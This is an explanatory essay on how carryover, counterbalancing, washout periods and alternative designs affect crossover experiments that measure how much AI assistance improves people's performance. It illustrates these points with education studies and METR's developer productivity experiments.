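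This example is invented, and nobody knows how quickly effort recovers. Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more easily after losing the AI, but they tested people within minutes of the loss. Effort could plausibly recover after a night's sleep or a weekend. A short gap would then remove the carryover that makes AI look more useful than it is, but leave most of the carryover that makes it look less useful.

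A longer gap also gives people more time to drop out. Contractor and Reyes got 97 percent of students back after a gap of only a week by paying $5 for one session and $50 for both, and by sending reminders. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026) describes a pain trial in which patients chose how long to spend on each treatment. The trial's researchers limited the total time to 12 weeks to reduce dropout.

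Dropout during a washout period can cancel the benefit of waiting. Without a washout, the forty-person crossover has a typical error of about 4.4 points, including a bias of 3 points. If 16 people failed to return after seven weeks, the standard error would rise from 3.2 to 4.1 points. The typical error would then be about 4.1 points if all the carryover faded, and 4.4 if half of it were permanent. The wait would therefore reduce the typical error only slightly or not at all, even if the people who left were no different from those who stayed.

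The gap between sessions may also vary from person to person. Fink and colleagues required at least 24 hours, and some radiologists didn't return for nearly four weeks. If people who did badly in the first session put off the second, weak participants will have had longer washouts than strong ones.

Participants can study during the washout period. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 5 percent looked up more about their topic between sessions and fewer than 1 percent studied it, but they did not know another test was coming. People who expect a second session, and extra money for doing well in it, have a good reason to prepare. Researchers could keep the second task secret, but participants will probably guess it resembles the first.

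Many participants will also use AI at home during the gap. More than 80 percent of students at Contractor and Reyes's college already did. Participants who worked unaided first may become better at using AI during the gap, which would raise their scores when they get it in the second session. Those who had AI first may ask a chatbot about whatever they didn't understand. A ban on AI use would be hard to enforce over several weeks, so it is worth at least asking participants about their use when they return.

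If the developer updates the AI model between sessions, people in the unaided-first sequence use a newer model than people in the AI-first sequence. If the old model gives an uplift of 15 points and the new one gives 20, the crossover estimate with no carryover would be 17.5 points, which is wrong for both models. Researchers can prevent this by using a fixed version of the model, if the developer keeps it available.

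### Starting the measurement later

An active washout avoids a period without treatment. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* (Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) describes it as switching patients straight to the next treatment, but measuring its effect only once the previous treatment has worn off and the new one has settled. Doctors use it when leaving a patient untreated would be harmful. In studies that give repeated doses, the FDA similarly lets people start the second drug before they have cleared the first, as long as they take the second for long enough, for example five half-lives, before the measurements begin.

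Researchers can also account for washout in the analysis by ignoring early measurements or giving them less weight. Konigorski and colleagues give the example of discarding the first day of a week-long treatment. This saves time because the old treatment wears off while the new one takes effect.

After switching conditions, participants in an AI experiment could do an unscored warm-up task before the main one. People who have just lost the AI could get used to working alone, and people who have just gained it could learn how to use it. If the problem is a brief loss of effort, twenty minutes of warm-up might work about as well as a night's break, without the risk of dropout. The first session should include a warm-up of the same length to keep the two scores comparable.

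A warm-up is unlikely to remove what people learned from the AI, and may well strengthen it, because a novice who practises alone after an AI session will probably use the method the AI taught them. A drug, by contrast, leaves the body whatever the patient does next. Chatters and colleagues point out that patients can also remember how they answered a questionnaire in earlier periods, which an active washout wouldn't prevent either.

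A long warm-up would also change what the study measures. By the time scoring began in the second session, everyone would have worked both with and without AI. The groups' knowledge might then be more similar, because those who first worked alone would have had a chance to catch up. But the study could no longer measure how much AI helps someone attempting the task for the first time.

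## Do counterbalanced orders and fresh tasks solve the problem?

Since waiting may not remove what people have learned, researchers also try to limit how much that learning affects the results. They can start half the participants with AI and half without it, and set a new task in each session. These precautions are easy and worth taking because they deal with practice, differences in difficulty and remembered answers. But a novice who learned a good method from the AI can still use it in the next session, despite the counterbalanced order and often despite the new task.

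### What counterbalancing cancels

Ho and Min imagine a study of whether background music affects concentration, in which everyone solves problems in silence and then solves more with music playing. People may do better the second time because they know the format, or worse because they are tired, and either change would look like an effect of the music. Starting half the participants with music cancels these period effects and equal carryover, but not differential carryover. Even with exactly twenty novices in each order, a 6-point difference in carryover would lower the estimated uplift from 15 to 12.

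*Control Problems in Experimental Research*, a psychology textbook chapter, says that counterbalancing normally works better for progressive effects, such as practice and fatigue, than for carryover. In *Within-Subjects Designs*, Greenwald (1976) calls counterbalancing "only partially adequate" when traces of one drug remain while a researcher tests another, because one drug may interfere with the other but not the reverse.

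### Unequal transfer in psychology

Psychologists have discussed this problem since at least 1966, when E. C. Poulton and P. R. Freeman published a paper on asymmetrical transfer in balanced experiments. In *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, a guide for researchers who test computer interfaces, MacKenzie explains that transfer is asymmetrical when one condition gains or loses more than another from whatever came before it. The effect of learning then depends on the order of the conditions.

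Participants often carry a strategy from one condition to the next. *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?* defines asymmetric transfer as a strategy that a participant develops in one condition and keeps using in another where it doesn't fit. The study used three separate groups to avoid this. In an AI experiment, it could happen in either order. Someone who starts with AI may get used to describing a fault and waiting for an answer, which is useless once the AI is gone. Someone who starts alone may keep checking every cable by hand and hardly use the AI once it is available. That habit would make λ_U negative and the estimated uplift too low.

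*Making decisions immediately post-stress* reports a possible case of carryover from a brain-scanning experiment. Participants made risky choices after a stressful session and after a control session, in counterbalanced order. Both groups responded faster in the second block of choices, a practice effect that counterbalancing can cancel. But the group that started with stress responded more slowly than the other group, which the researchers took as a sign that the stress had carried over. Lingering stress would also slow people down in the control condition, hiding some of the effect of stress on speed. The evidence is weak, though, because that group may have contained slower people.

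To check whether counterbalancing worked, MacKenzie recommends a similar comparison between the groups that took different orders, where the hoped-for result is no significant difference. With two conditions, this is the carryover test on people's totals, so in a small study a non-significant result is very weak evidence that counterbalancing worked. MacKenzie's other advice, to use separate groups if there is any sign that transfer might be unequal, is better.

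Greenwald considers separate groups obligatory if the question is how a treatment affects people with minimal practice, since everyone in a later session has already practised. If the question is about a highly practised skill, the researcher can train everyone until their scores stop improving before introducing the treatments in counterbalanced order. This could work for security professionals who diagnose network faults every day, but novices trained this way would no longer represent the novice population.

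Greenwald still thought that warnings against within-subject designs had gone too far. Poulton had argued that researchers should ordinarily avoid them, because exposure to one treatment changes how people respond to another. Greenwald replied that receiving only one treatment is also a context, and that the best context is the one in which people will encounter the treatment outside the laboratory. A student who uses AI for homework and then takes exams without it is in much the same position as a participant in a crossover. The argument gives little support for using a crossover to study newcomers, because they have never had access to the AI.

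### Orders for more than two conditions

Some uplift studies compare several kinds of help. Suppose novices work with no tools (A), a search engine (B), a chatbot (C) and an AI agent that can run commands (D). Four conditions have 24 possible orders, too many for a small study to fill evenly. A Latin square uses four of these orders, chosen so that each condition appears once in every position. The table shows two such squares.

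| Group | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, A | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, A, B, C | D, A, C, B |

In the simple square, B comes immediately after A in three of the four groups, as MacKenzie points out. The agent likewise follows the chatbot in three groups, so its results would get most of the benefit of whatever participants learned from the chatbot. The other square avoids this because every condition comes immediately after every other condition exactly once. Such designs are called Williams designs. Williams (1949) showed in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* that an even number of conditions needs only as many orders as there are conditions, while an odd number needs twice as many. Three conditions therefore need all six possible orders.

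*Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* used a Williams design to order the 372 sentences each participant rated. Rating a sentence is quick, so one person can experience every transition between conditions many times. A novice who spends an hour on each network fault might manage only four sessions, which is too few to repeat every transition that often.

The simple averages from a Williams design can still be biased, because no condition ever follows itself. Chatbot scores include carryover from the other three conditions but never from the chatbot itself. If carryover lasts for one session, the comparison between the chatbot and no tools is off by a quarter of the 6-point differential carryover between them, or 1.5 points. But someone who has understood a method may remember it through all the later sessions. Since the chatbot comes before the no-tools condition in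 half the groups and after it in the other half, the error would then be half the differential carryover, or 3 points, the same as in a two-session crossover.

Williams intended researchers to go beyond simple averages and use the balance to estimate what each condition leaves behind, then subtract it. This works if their model of carryover is correct. For longer-lasting carryover, Williams described larger sets of orders (twelve for four conditions). These balance all the earlier conditions but don't account for interactions between what different conditions leave behind. Learning probably produces such interactions, since a novice who has learned a method from the search engine can't learn it again from the chatbot. With two conditions, a Williams design is the ordinary crossover, which can't separate carryover from uplift.

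### A new task for each session

If the novices diagnosed the same fault twice, anyone who solved it the first time would already know the answer. The usual solution is to prepare two tasks, X and Y, and cross the order of the tasks with the order of the conditions. This gives four groups of ten novices. In the table, Y is the harder task, and nothing carries over from the first task to the second. Without AI, novices average 45 points on X and 35 on Y, and AI adds 15 points on either task.

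| Group | First session | Second session | AI minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, task X: 60 | Unaided, task Y: 35 | 25 |
| 2 | AI, task Y: 50 | Unaided, task X: 45 | 5 |
| 3 | Unaided, task X: 45 | AI, task Y: 50 | 5 |
| 4 | Unaided, task Y: 35 | AI, task X: 60 | 25 |

Nobody repeats a task, and the average of the four differences is 15. A study with only groups 1 and 4 would counterbalance the order of the conditions and still report an uplift of 25, because everyone would use the AI on the easier task. The analyst also needs to account for the difference in difficulty, because treating the 25s and 5s as random variation between people would raise the standard error from 3.2 to about 3.5 points.

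Groups 1 and 3 would be enough to cancel the effect of task difficulty, since everyone would do X first and the average would still be 15. Many education studies use this simpler plan, which suits a course with a fixed timetable. But its first-period comparison covers only X. If the AI helps more with X than with Y, the uplift will shrink from the first session to the second, the same pattern that differential carryover produces.

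With all four groups, some people do each task with AI in the first session and others do it without. The analyst can then see whether uplift differs between the tasks before anything has carried over. But with ten people in each group, the standard error of the difference in uplift would be almost 13 points.

### What people can still use on a new task

A new task stops people from reusing a remembered answer, as long as the two tasks have no answers in common. It works less well if participants talk to each other, because someone who did a task in the first session can describe it to a friend who will do it in the second. Researchers can hold sessions close together, recruit people who don't know each other, or ask participants whether they had already heard about the task.

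People can easily carry a method from one task to another. Suppose the fault in X is a mistyped address and the fault in Y is a damaged cable. An AI that explains how to test one link at a time teaches the novice to find both. If Y is instead to set up a secure wireless network, the method is less useful, although some of the vocabulary may still help.

In the Tennessee experiment with an AI maths tutor, the small, uncertain gain a week later hardly extended to unpractised questions, which hints that such learning can be narrow. But a chatbot that teaches a general way of investigating problems could affect performance on a wider range of tasks.

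Lower effort may carry over even when the tasks are very different. Someone who has become impatient with working alone could be just as impatient with a wireless network as with a damaged cable. Changing the task can remove one kind of carryover and expose another. In the earlier washout example, the estimate was correct at first only because retained knowledge offset a 6-point loss from lower effort. If an unfamiliar second task made that knowledge useless but left effort low, the differential carryover would be −6 and the estimated uplift would be 18 points.

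A one-day washout might let participants recover their effort, but they could still remember what they learned. A different task could limit the use of that knowledge without restoring effort. Combining a different task with a short break would therefore make more sense than relying on either one.

### Experiments that teach two topics

Education researchers often use different topics in the two sessions. Riddell, Jhun and colleagues (2017), in *Does the Flipped Classroom Improve Learning in Graduate Medical Education?*, compared lectures with a flipped classroom, in which students watch a video at home and use class time for discussion. The participants were doctors in three American emergency medicine training programmes. Each doctor had a 50-minute lecture on either headache or acute low back pain, and a 20-minute video with a 30-minute discussion on the other topic. The two classes were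 in consecutive hours.

Of 82 doctors, 73 completed both subjects. The table gives their average percentage scores on ten-question tests.

| Subject and format | Before | Immediately after | About 90 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, flipped | 66 | 77 | 70 |
| Back pain, lecture | 63 | 76 | 75 |
| Headache, flipped | 78 | 80 | 84 |
| Headache, lecture | 82 | 75 | 81 |

Averaged over the two subjects, the flipped classroom was 3 points ahead immediately afterwards and 1 point behind at the last test. Riddell and colleagues reasonably conclude that the formats were essentially equivalent. But they analysed each subject separately, comparing about 37 doctors taught in one format with about 37 different doctors taught in the other. This turned the crossover into two parallel-group comparisons and lost the precision of comparing each doctor's own results under the two formats.

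The paper reports no test for an effect of order. Learning about headaches probably does little to improve a doctor's score on a back pain test, so carried-over knowledge is not a serious concern here. But the two periods overlapped, because doctors received the video links days before either class. A doctor assigned to the flipped format for the second class could have watched its video before attending the first.

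Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, used a similar plan to test an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course with 194 students. In the first week, one group learned about surface tension at home with a tutor based on GPT-4, while the other attended a class with group activities. The following week, the groups switched methods and studied fluid flow. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor had complete solutions and instructions to keep students actively involved.

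In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Kestin and colleagues conclude that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class. They base this on median test scores, which were 2.75 across all students before the lessons, 4.5 after a lesson with the tutor, and 3.5 after a lesson in class.

Ford (2026), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis*, compared each student's score with that student's own pretest and found a smaller advantage for the tutor. The median gain was about 1.6 points with the tutor and 1.2 in class, a difference of roughly 30 percent. In a model that adjusted for the pretest, the tutor's estimated advantage was 0.69 points (standard error 0.12). The "twice as much" result depends on subtracting one overall median from everyone's score.

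Ford also found that only 122 of the 194 students (63 percent) had scores from both conditions. Judging from the group sizes, another 52 had a score only from the class and 20 only from the tutor. Among students with both scores, the advantage was 0.61 points. This small drop does not suggest that the missing scores created the result, but more than a third of the students could not be compared with themselves.

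Kestin and colleagues' regression adjusts for topic and test version, and neither made much difference. Since surface tension always came first, adjusting for topic also removes any general change between weeks, but it would not detect differential carryover. Ford could not check for it either, because the shared data had no column for the week or topic. The pretest before the second lesson could help check for it. If an AI lesson on surface tension also taught students something about fluids, the group that had it would start the second week with a higher pretest score, apart from chance.

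Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, randomised the order of the topics as well. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven schools in England and analysed the results of 344. Every pupil studied one history text with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and another either by taking notes (184 pupils) or by taking notes and using the chatbot (160). Each text took 10 to 15 minutes. Three days later, the pupils took an unannounced test. They understood and remembered more of the text when they had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they had used the chatbot alone. Most preferred the chatbot to taking notes.

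Kreijkes and colleagues closely matched their texts on apartheid and the Cuban missile crisis. One had 386 words and the other 385, each had 26 sentences and 50 main ideas, and pupils rated them equally difficult. Yet pupils found it harder to recall facts about apartheid than about the missile crisis, and easier to answer questions that required a deeper understanding of apartheid. Because the tests still differed in difficulty, the researchers needed to randomise the order of the texts and adjust for differences between the texts in the analysis.

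Testing pupils on both texts on the same day meant that their mood or effort that day affected both scores. Same-day testing could not prevent carryover during the study session, when a pupil who had just taken notes might read the next text more actively. Kreijkes and colleagues mention possible carryover as a reason for caution when comparing the two note-taking conditions, since no pupil experienced both.

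Separate topics protect these education studies from carried-over knowledge better than fresh tasks would protect a typical uplift study. The education studies aimed to measure how much people learned about a particular topic, so knowledge of the first topic mattered only if it helped with the second. An uplift study usually measures a general ability, such as diagnosing faults, using two tasks chosen because both require it. Anything the AI teaches about that ability in the first session is therefore likely to help in the second.

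### The price of using very different tasks

Making the tasks less alike reduces the transfer of knowledge, but it also lowers ρ, because a person who is good at one task may not be good at the other. The next table gives invented values for three pairs of tasks. The typical error, in points, again combines the bias with random error.

| Tasks | ρ | Differential carryover | Typical error, 40 people | Typical error, 400 people |
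|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.5 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Less similar | 0.2 | 2 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

With forty people, the choice of tasks hardly matters, because the loss of precision cancels nearly all the benefit of the smaller bias. With 400, random error is small and the less similar tasks are clearly better. An unadjusted parallel-group trial would typically be off by 6.3 points with forty people or 2.0 with 400. Even the unrelated tasks would give a smaller typical error than that, but only if effort didn't carry over either.

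Short or unreliable tests lower ρ further. In Riddell and colleagues' flipped-classroom trial, the two headache tests had reliabilities of 0.54 and 0.44 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.86 and 0.80 for the back pain tests. A pilot in which people do both tasks without AI would show whether their scores on the two tasks correlate strongly enough to make a crossover worthwhile.

Using different tasks also limits what the researcher can claim about each one. Since nobody does the same task both with and without AI, the uplift on any one task has to be estimated by comparing different people. In the forty-person study, twenty people do task X with AI and twenty do it without, so the standard error for that task alone is 6.3 points, the same as in a parallel-group trial. The crossover's standard error of 3.2 points applies only to the average uplift over both tasks. If the AI adds 25 points to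 fault diagnosis and 5 to wireless security, the average of 15 is too low for the first task and too high for the second.

Individual differences also become harder to interpret. A person who scores 20 points higher with AI may have benefited from it, or may be better at the task they did with it.

### Always working unaided first

A researcher whose main worry is that people will learn from the AI could have everyone work unaided first and use the AI second. No knowledge from the AI session could then affect the unaided scores. *The influence of error detection and error significance*, a study of how people process their own mistakes, used a fixed order for this reason. The condition in which participants judged whether each of their responses had been correct always came second. The researchers expected these judgements to draw people's attention to their errors, and expected the extra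 attention to persist if this condition came first. They expected no such carryover in the other direction, so counterbalancing wouldn't have cancelled it.

When everyone works unaided first and with AI second, time spent on the task could also explain any difference between the conditions. The score rises from the first session to the second by the uplift plus any gain from practice. If practice and familiarity with the format add 7 points for the novices, their average goes from 40 unaided to 62 with AI, and the estimated uplift is 22 points instead of the true 15. The standard error would still be 3.2 points, so the 95 percent interval would run from about 16 to 28 and exclude the true uplift. Counterbalancing the tasks would remove differences in difficulty but leave the practice effect.

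With a fixed order, nobody has AI in the first session, so the study also loses its first-period comparison and has no randomised comparison between AI and no AI. The change in scores can still give a rough upper limit on the AI's benefit if practice helps and fatigue is slight. If scores rose by only 3 points in the AI session, a large benefit would be unlikely, allowing for random error. But if the first session was tiring, fatigue in the second could hide a real benefit.

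Practice causes the opposite error when AI comes first. *When ChatGPT joins the team* (Agostini, Serbati and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 trainee teachers who worked in 21 groups and designed two lessons in a single session. The study counterbalanced the knowledge tests but used a sequential plan to assess the lesson designs. It found no detectable decline in the phase immediately after the trainees lost access to ChatGPT. They may have kept what they learned from it, but practice on one lesson could also have made up for losing its help on the next. With only 21 groups, the study could also easily have missed a moderate decline.

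Researchers can repair the unaided-first design by adding a group that works unaided twice. Everyone starts without AI, and the researchers then randomly assign half the participants to use it in the second session. If the AI group then averages 62 and the other group averages 47, the estimated uplift from AI is 15 points, because both groups have had the same practice. Researchers should keep the assignment secret until everyone has finished the first session. The result applies to people who have already practised once, and the uplift may be different for newcomers.

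The repaired design is a parallel-group trial in which the first session serves as a pretest. It loses much of the crossover's precision, with a standard error of about 5.5 points for forty novices. Putting only a few people in the group that stays unaided, to save participants, would make the study depend heavily on those few. With thirty novices in the AI group and ten in the other, the standard error would rise to 6.3 points, the same as for an equally split parallel-group trial of forty people with no pretest.

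## Do longer sequences or many randomised tasks per person help?

The unaided-first design improved once some people stayed unaided for both sessions, because their scores showed the effect of practice alone. In an ordinary crossover, everyone who works unaided in the second session has just used the AI, and everyone who uses the AI in the second session has just worked unaided, so the analyst can't separate the effect of the current session from carryover from the previous one. Adding sequences in which some people repeat a condition lets the analyst separate the two.

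### Keeping some people in the same condition

Balaam's design, named after the statistician L. N. Balaam, adds two groups to the two-period crossover, one that has AI in both sessions and one that never has it. With forty novices, each of the four groups has ten people. The table gives each group's average scores in the earlier case where an AI session adds 8 points to the next score and an unaided session adds 2.

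| Group | First session | Second session | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then AI | 55 | 63 | +8 |
| AI, then unaided | 55 | 48 | −7 |
| Unaided, then AI | 40 | 57 | +17 |
| Unaided, then unaided | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The top two groups had the same first session, so the difference between their changes (8 and −7) is the true uplift of 15 points. The bottom two groups also give 15. The two groups that never switched changed by 8 and 2 points, so the differential carryover is 6 points. A period effect would add the same amount to every change, so it would cancel in these comparisons.

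These comparisons of changes give an uplift estimate with a standard error of 6.3 points, no better than an unadjusted parallel-group trial of forty people. A mixed model, which also uses the differences between people's overall scores, reduces the standard error to 4.1. The ordinary crossover's standard error is 3.2, but only if the researcher assumes that differential carryover is zero. Dropping that assumption reduces precision as much as losing 17 of the 40 participants would. The standard error of the estimated carryover is 5.9 points, compared with 11 in the two-sequence crossover, but the chance of detecting a 6-point difference is still only about 18 percent.

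Balaam's design also lets researchers compare second-session scores without modelling carryover. People who have already used the AI score 63 with it and 48 without it, so using it again adds 15 points. People who have practised alone score 57 with the AI and 42 without it, so getting it for the first time also adds 15 points. The gap between always having the AI and never having it would be 21 points if carryover explains the crossover's averages, and 9 points if a score ceiling does. But a comparison between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 9 points, so an experiment with forty novices often couldn't distinguish these explanations.

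### Adding a third session

Another option is to give everyone three sessions. Half the novices follow the order AI, unaided, unaided, and the other half follow unaided, AI, AI. If carryover lasts for one session, the averages are:

| Sequence | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unaided, unaided | 55 | 48 | 42 |
| Unaided, AI, AI | 40 | 57 | 63 |
| Second row minus first | −15 | 9 | 21 |

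In the second session, the group without AI benefits from a previous AI session, which shrinks the AI group's lead to 9 points. In the third session, the AI group has that benefit, and its lead grows to 21. The true uplift is the average of the two leads, 15, and the differential carryover is half the difference between them, 6. If luck put abler people in one group, all three gaps would shift equally. The analyst can remove that shift by subtracting the first gap, which is negative because the other group had AI then, from the average of the other two and halving the result: (15 − (−15))/2 = 15.

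The standard error is 2.7 points for the uplift and 3.2 for the differential carryover. Allowing for carryover barely reduces the precision of the uplift estimate here, because carryover lowers one gap by as much as it raises the other. However, each person has to complete an extra session. With the same 80 sessions as the ordinary crossover, a team could run about 27 people through all three, for a standard error of 3.4 points compared with the ordinary crossover's 3.2. If the assumptions held, allowing for carryover would be well worth that small loss of precision.

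### Knowledge that lasts

Those figures assume that carryover disappears after one session and is the same size whatever condition follows. Knowledge probably violates both assumptions. People who learn a method still know it in later sessions, and that knowledge may help them less when an AI can apply the method for them. Cruces and colleagues' results suggested that knowledge that adds 8 points without AI might add only 2 with it.

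The next table shows how the three-session design performs when these assumptions fail. In every row the true uplift for newcomers is 15 points, and an unaided session adds 2 points to later work.

| What an AI session adds | Gap in each session | Estimated uplift | Estimated differential carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points to the next session only | −15, 9, 21 | 15 | 6 |
| 8 points to every later session | −15, 9, 15 | 13.5 | 3 |
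| To the next session only: 8 points if unaided, 2 with AI | −15, 9, 15 | 13.5 | 3 |
| To every later session: 8 points if unaided, 2 with AI | −15, 9, 9 | 12 | 0 |

(In the second and fourth rows, what people gain from an unaided session also lasts.)

The last row is the most worrying, and probably the closest to what happens when an AI teaches a novice something. The estimate is 12, as biased as the one from the two-session crossover, and the estimated carryover is zero. A larger study would only make the researchers more confident in the mistaken conclusion that nothing had carried over.

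Balaam's design is more robust. It has only two sessions, so whether knowledge lasts beyond the next session doesn't affect the results. If knowledge helps less when AI is present, the group with AI twice scores 57 instead of 63. The uplift is then correctly estimated as 9 points for people who have already used the AI and 15 for people who have practised alone. A mixed model that assumes a single uplift would combine these figures with the first-session result and give about 13.

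### What a carryover term can recover

A mixed model can't correct a wrong assumption about carryover. The usual carryover term depends only on the condition in the previous session. With more than two sequences, the model can estimate this term properly, provided that carryover actually follows that pattern.

A researcher who expects knowledge to accumulate could instead count all of a person's earlier AI sessions. For the second row of the table, this version correctly gives an uplift of 15 and a differential carryover of 6. But if carryover disappeared after one session, as in the first row, it would wrongly give 18 and 12. Both versions fit the three gaps exactly, so the fit can't show which is right. The researcher has to choose between them based on what they know about the task, ideally before collecting the data, and report how much the estimates depend on that choice.

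### Trials that keep switching one patient's treatment

In medicine, an N-of-1 trial switches a single patient between treatments many more times than an ordinary crossover does, usually in a random order, to find out which one works for that patient. An ordinary crossover can't show this reliably. Konigorski and colleagues note that patients who seem to respond in one crossover often don't respond when researchers repeat it.

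N-of-1 trials have much the same requirements as other crossovers. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* (Schmid and Yang, 2022) also assumes that outcomes return to their starting level after each period, but a novice's skill doesn't.

Carryover is hard to estimate for one person even with repeated switching, because each person switches only a few times. Pooling many patients' trials gives more information, but Schmid and Yang point out that this requires carryover to follow some regular pattern, such as being stable over time and across people. For a drug, analysts can add a carryover term that halves with every half-life. Another approach adds separate effects for treatment given one day earlier, two days earlier and so on. Konigorski and colleagues still think it simpler to design the trial so that carryover doesn't arise, and they want evidence that it doesn't. That advice is sensible,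 but an AI study may be unable to follow it.

The order of the switches matters as much as their number. Suppose the forty novices had four sessions, with half following the order AI, unaided, AI, unaided and the other half following the reverse. After the first session, every session would follow one of the other type, which is the same problem as in the two-session crossover. Allowing for carryover would raise the standard error of the uplift from 2.2 points to about 5, which is worse than in the three-session design. Schmid and Yang warn that alternating designs can confound carryover with the order of treatments.

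A trial comparing two diets for children with inflammatory bowel disease used four periods of eight weeks, because patients who helped to design it thought that 16 consecutive weeks on the stricter diet would make more people drop out. Of the 54 children, 21 completed all four periods, 9 stopped after trying each diet once, and 24 withdrew before finishing both. Those who stayed had better results, and according to Konigorski and colleagues, many of those who left did so because the diets weren't helping them. Long sequences give people more chances to leave, often for reasons connected with the treatment. In AI experiments, people increasingly want to leave the condition without AI.

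### A coin flip for every task

Some jobs consist of many separate tasks, and a researcher can flip a coin for each task to decide whether the person may use AI on it. If the flips are independent and nobody rearranges the tasks afterwards, the previous task is equally likely to have involved AI whether or not the current one does. Carryover then adds the same amount to both conditions on average, so it cancels out when they are compared. It doesn't cancel in a two-session crossover, because the second condition is always the opposite of the first.

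Suppose each novice does ten short tasks in random order, exactly five of them with AI, and the analyst compares each person's two averages. An AI task is slightly more likely to come right after an unaided task than after another AI task, because there are five unaided tasks but only four other AI tasks. If the 6-point differential carryover affects only the next task, the bias is 0.6 points, compared with 3 in the two-session crossover.

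If every AI task added permanently to what a person knew, giving each person more tasks wouldn't reduce the bias in this comparison, which would stay at half the differential carryover from one task. More plausibly, people learn most from their first few AI tasks and little from the rest. The bias would then shrink as tasks were added, but the study would mostly measure uplift for people who had already learned from the AI. That is the right quantity for a company whose staff use AI every day, but not for a study of newcomers.

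The gain in precision can be large. Ten short tasks per person would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points if they were as reliable as the long ones, though they probably wouldn't be. The number of people also limits how precisely a study can estimate the average uplift in the wider population. If true uplift varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for that average would be 2.1 with ten tasks each, and even an unlimited number of tasks could reduce it only to 1.6.

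### METR's first developer study

The best-known experiments of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

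Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20 percent.

The analysis adjusted for developers' forecasts of how long each task would take, which served the same purpose as a pretest. Developers were wrong about the AI's effect but fairly good at judging which tasks would be long, and forecast and actual times correlated at about 0.6. By chance, the tasks with AI had slightly longer forecasts. Without the adjustment, they would have appeared to take 34 percent longer than the tasks without AI.

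This result is dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and models have improved greatly since. The design is still instructive, and so are the ways carryover could have affected the result despite randomisation. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, and sometimes worked on several at once. If they did the unaided tasks first, while they were fresh, the AI tasks would have looked slower. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues couldn't rule it out.

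Knowledge could also carry over from one task to another within a project. One developer said the AI had found a helper function for tests that they hadn't known existed. That developer could then use the function on a later task without AI, which would speed up the unaided work and hide some of the AI's benefit. Code can carry over too, since a later task may involve code that the AI wrote. These developers had five years of experience, so they probably had much less to learn about their projects than a novice would, and the carryover of knowledge was probably small.

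People can also get better at using AI during a study. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they left out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did. They saw a speedup for the one developer with more than 50 hours on Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the study, but a second developer later reported more than 100 hours of use before the study began, and including that person removes the speedup. Becker and colleagues also note that heavy users may lose some of their ability to work without AI, which could make AI look more helpful without making anyone faster.

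### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and concluded that its results were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. For the ten developers who returned from the first study, the estimated change in completion time with AI was −18 percent (interval −38 to +9). For the 47 new developers, it was −4 percent (interval −15 to +9). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but either could be due to chance.

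The bigger problem was that the study was missing some developers and tasks. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

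Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four, an average saving of 30 percent. If the developer submits only the first six, the study will find a saving of 10 percent. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but only for the submitted tasks. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would give a more precise estimate of the same 10 percent.

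Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. This creates a different bias if people abandon the longest tasks only when they can't use AI, because the remaining unaided tasks are then shorter than the AI ones and AI looks slower than it is. Adjusting for forecast times corrects only the part of this difference that the forecasts predicted. In the first study such losses were small and even, with seven unaided tasks and six AI tasks left undone by accident.

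METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That follows if developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most, but in the first study they were wrong even about whether it helped on average. In a partial check, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by a blogger called TFD, found that AI saved about 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5 percent on the others. This supports METR's interpretation only weakly, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose one that gave a larger difference. A rough adjustment for the missing people and tasks raised the estimated overall saving from 6 to 20 percent, but TFD deliberately favoured high values, and no analysis can recover data on tasks that nobody submitted.

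Selection of this kind is easy to confuse with carryover because both arise from people's experience with AI. Selection changes which tasks and people are in the data, while carryover changes how long a task takes because of what the person did before it. Paying developers to finish every task would reduce selection but would not address carryover, such as the helper function that one of them remembered. Randomising the task order would help with carryover but not selection.

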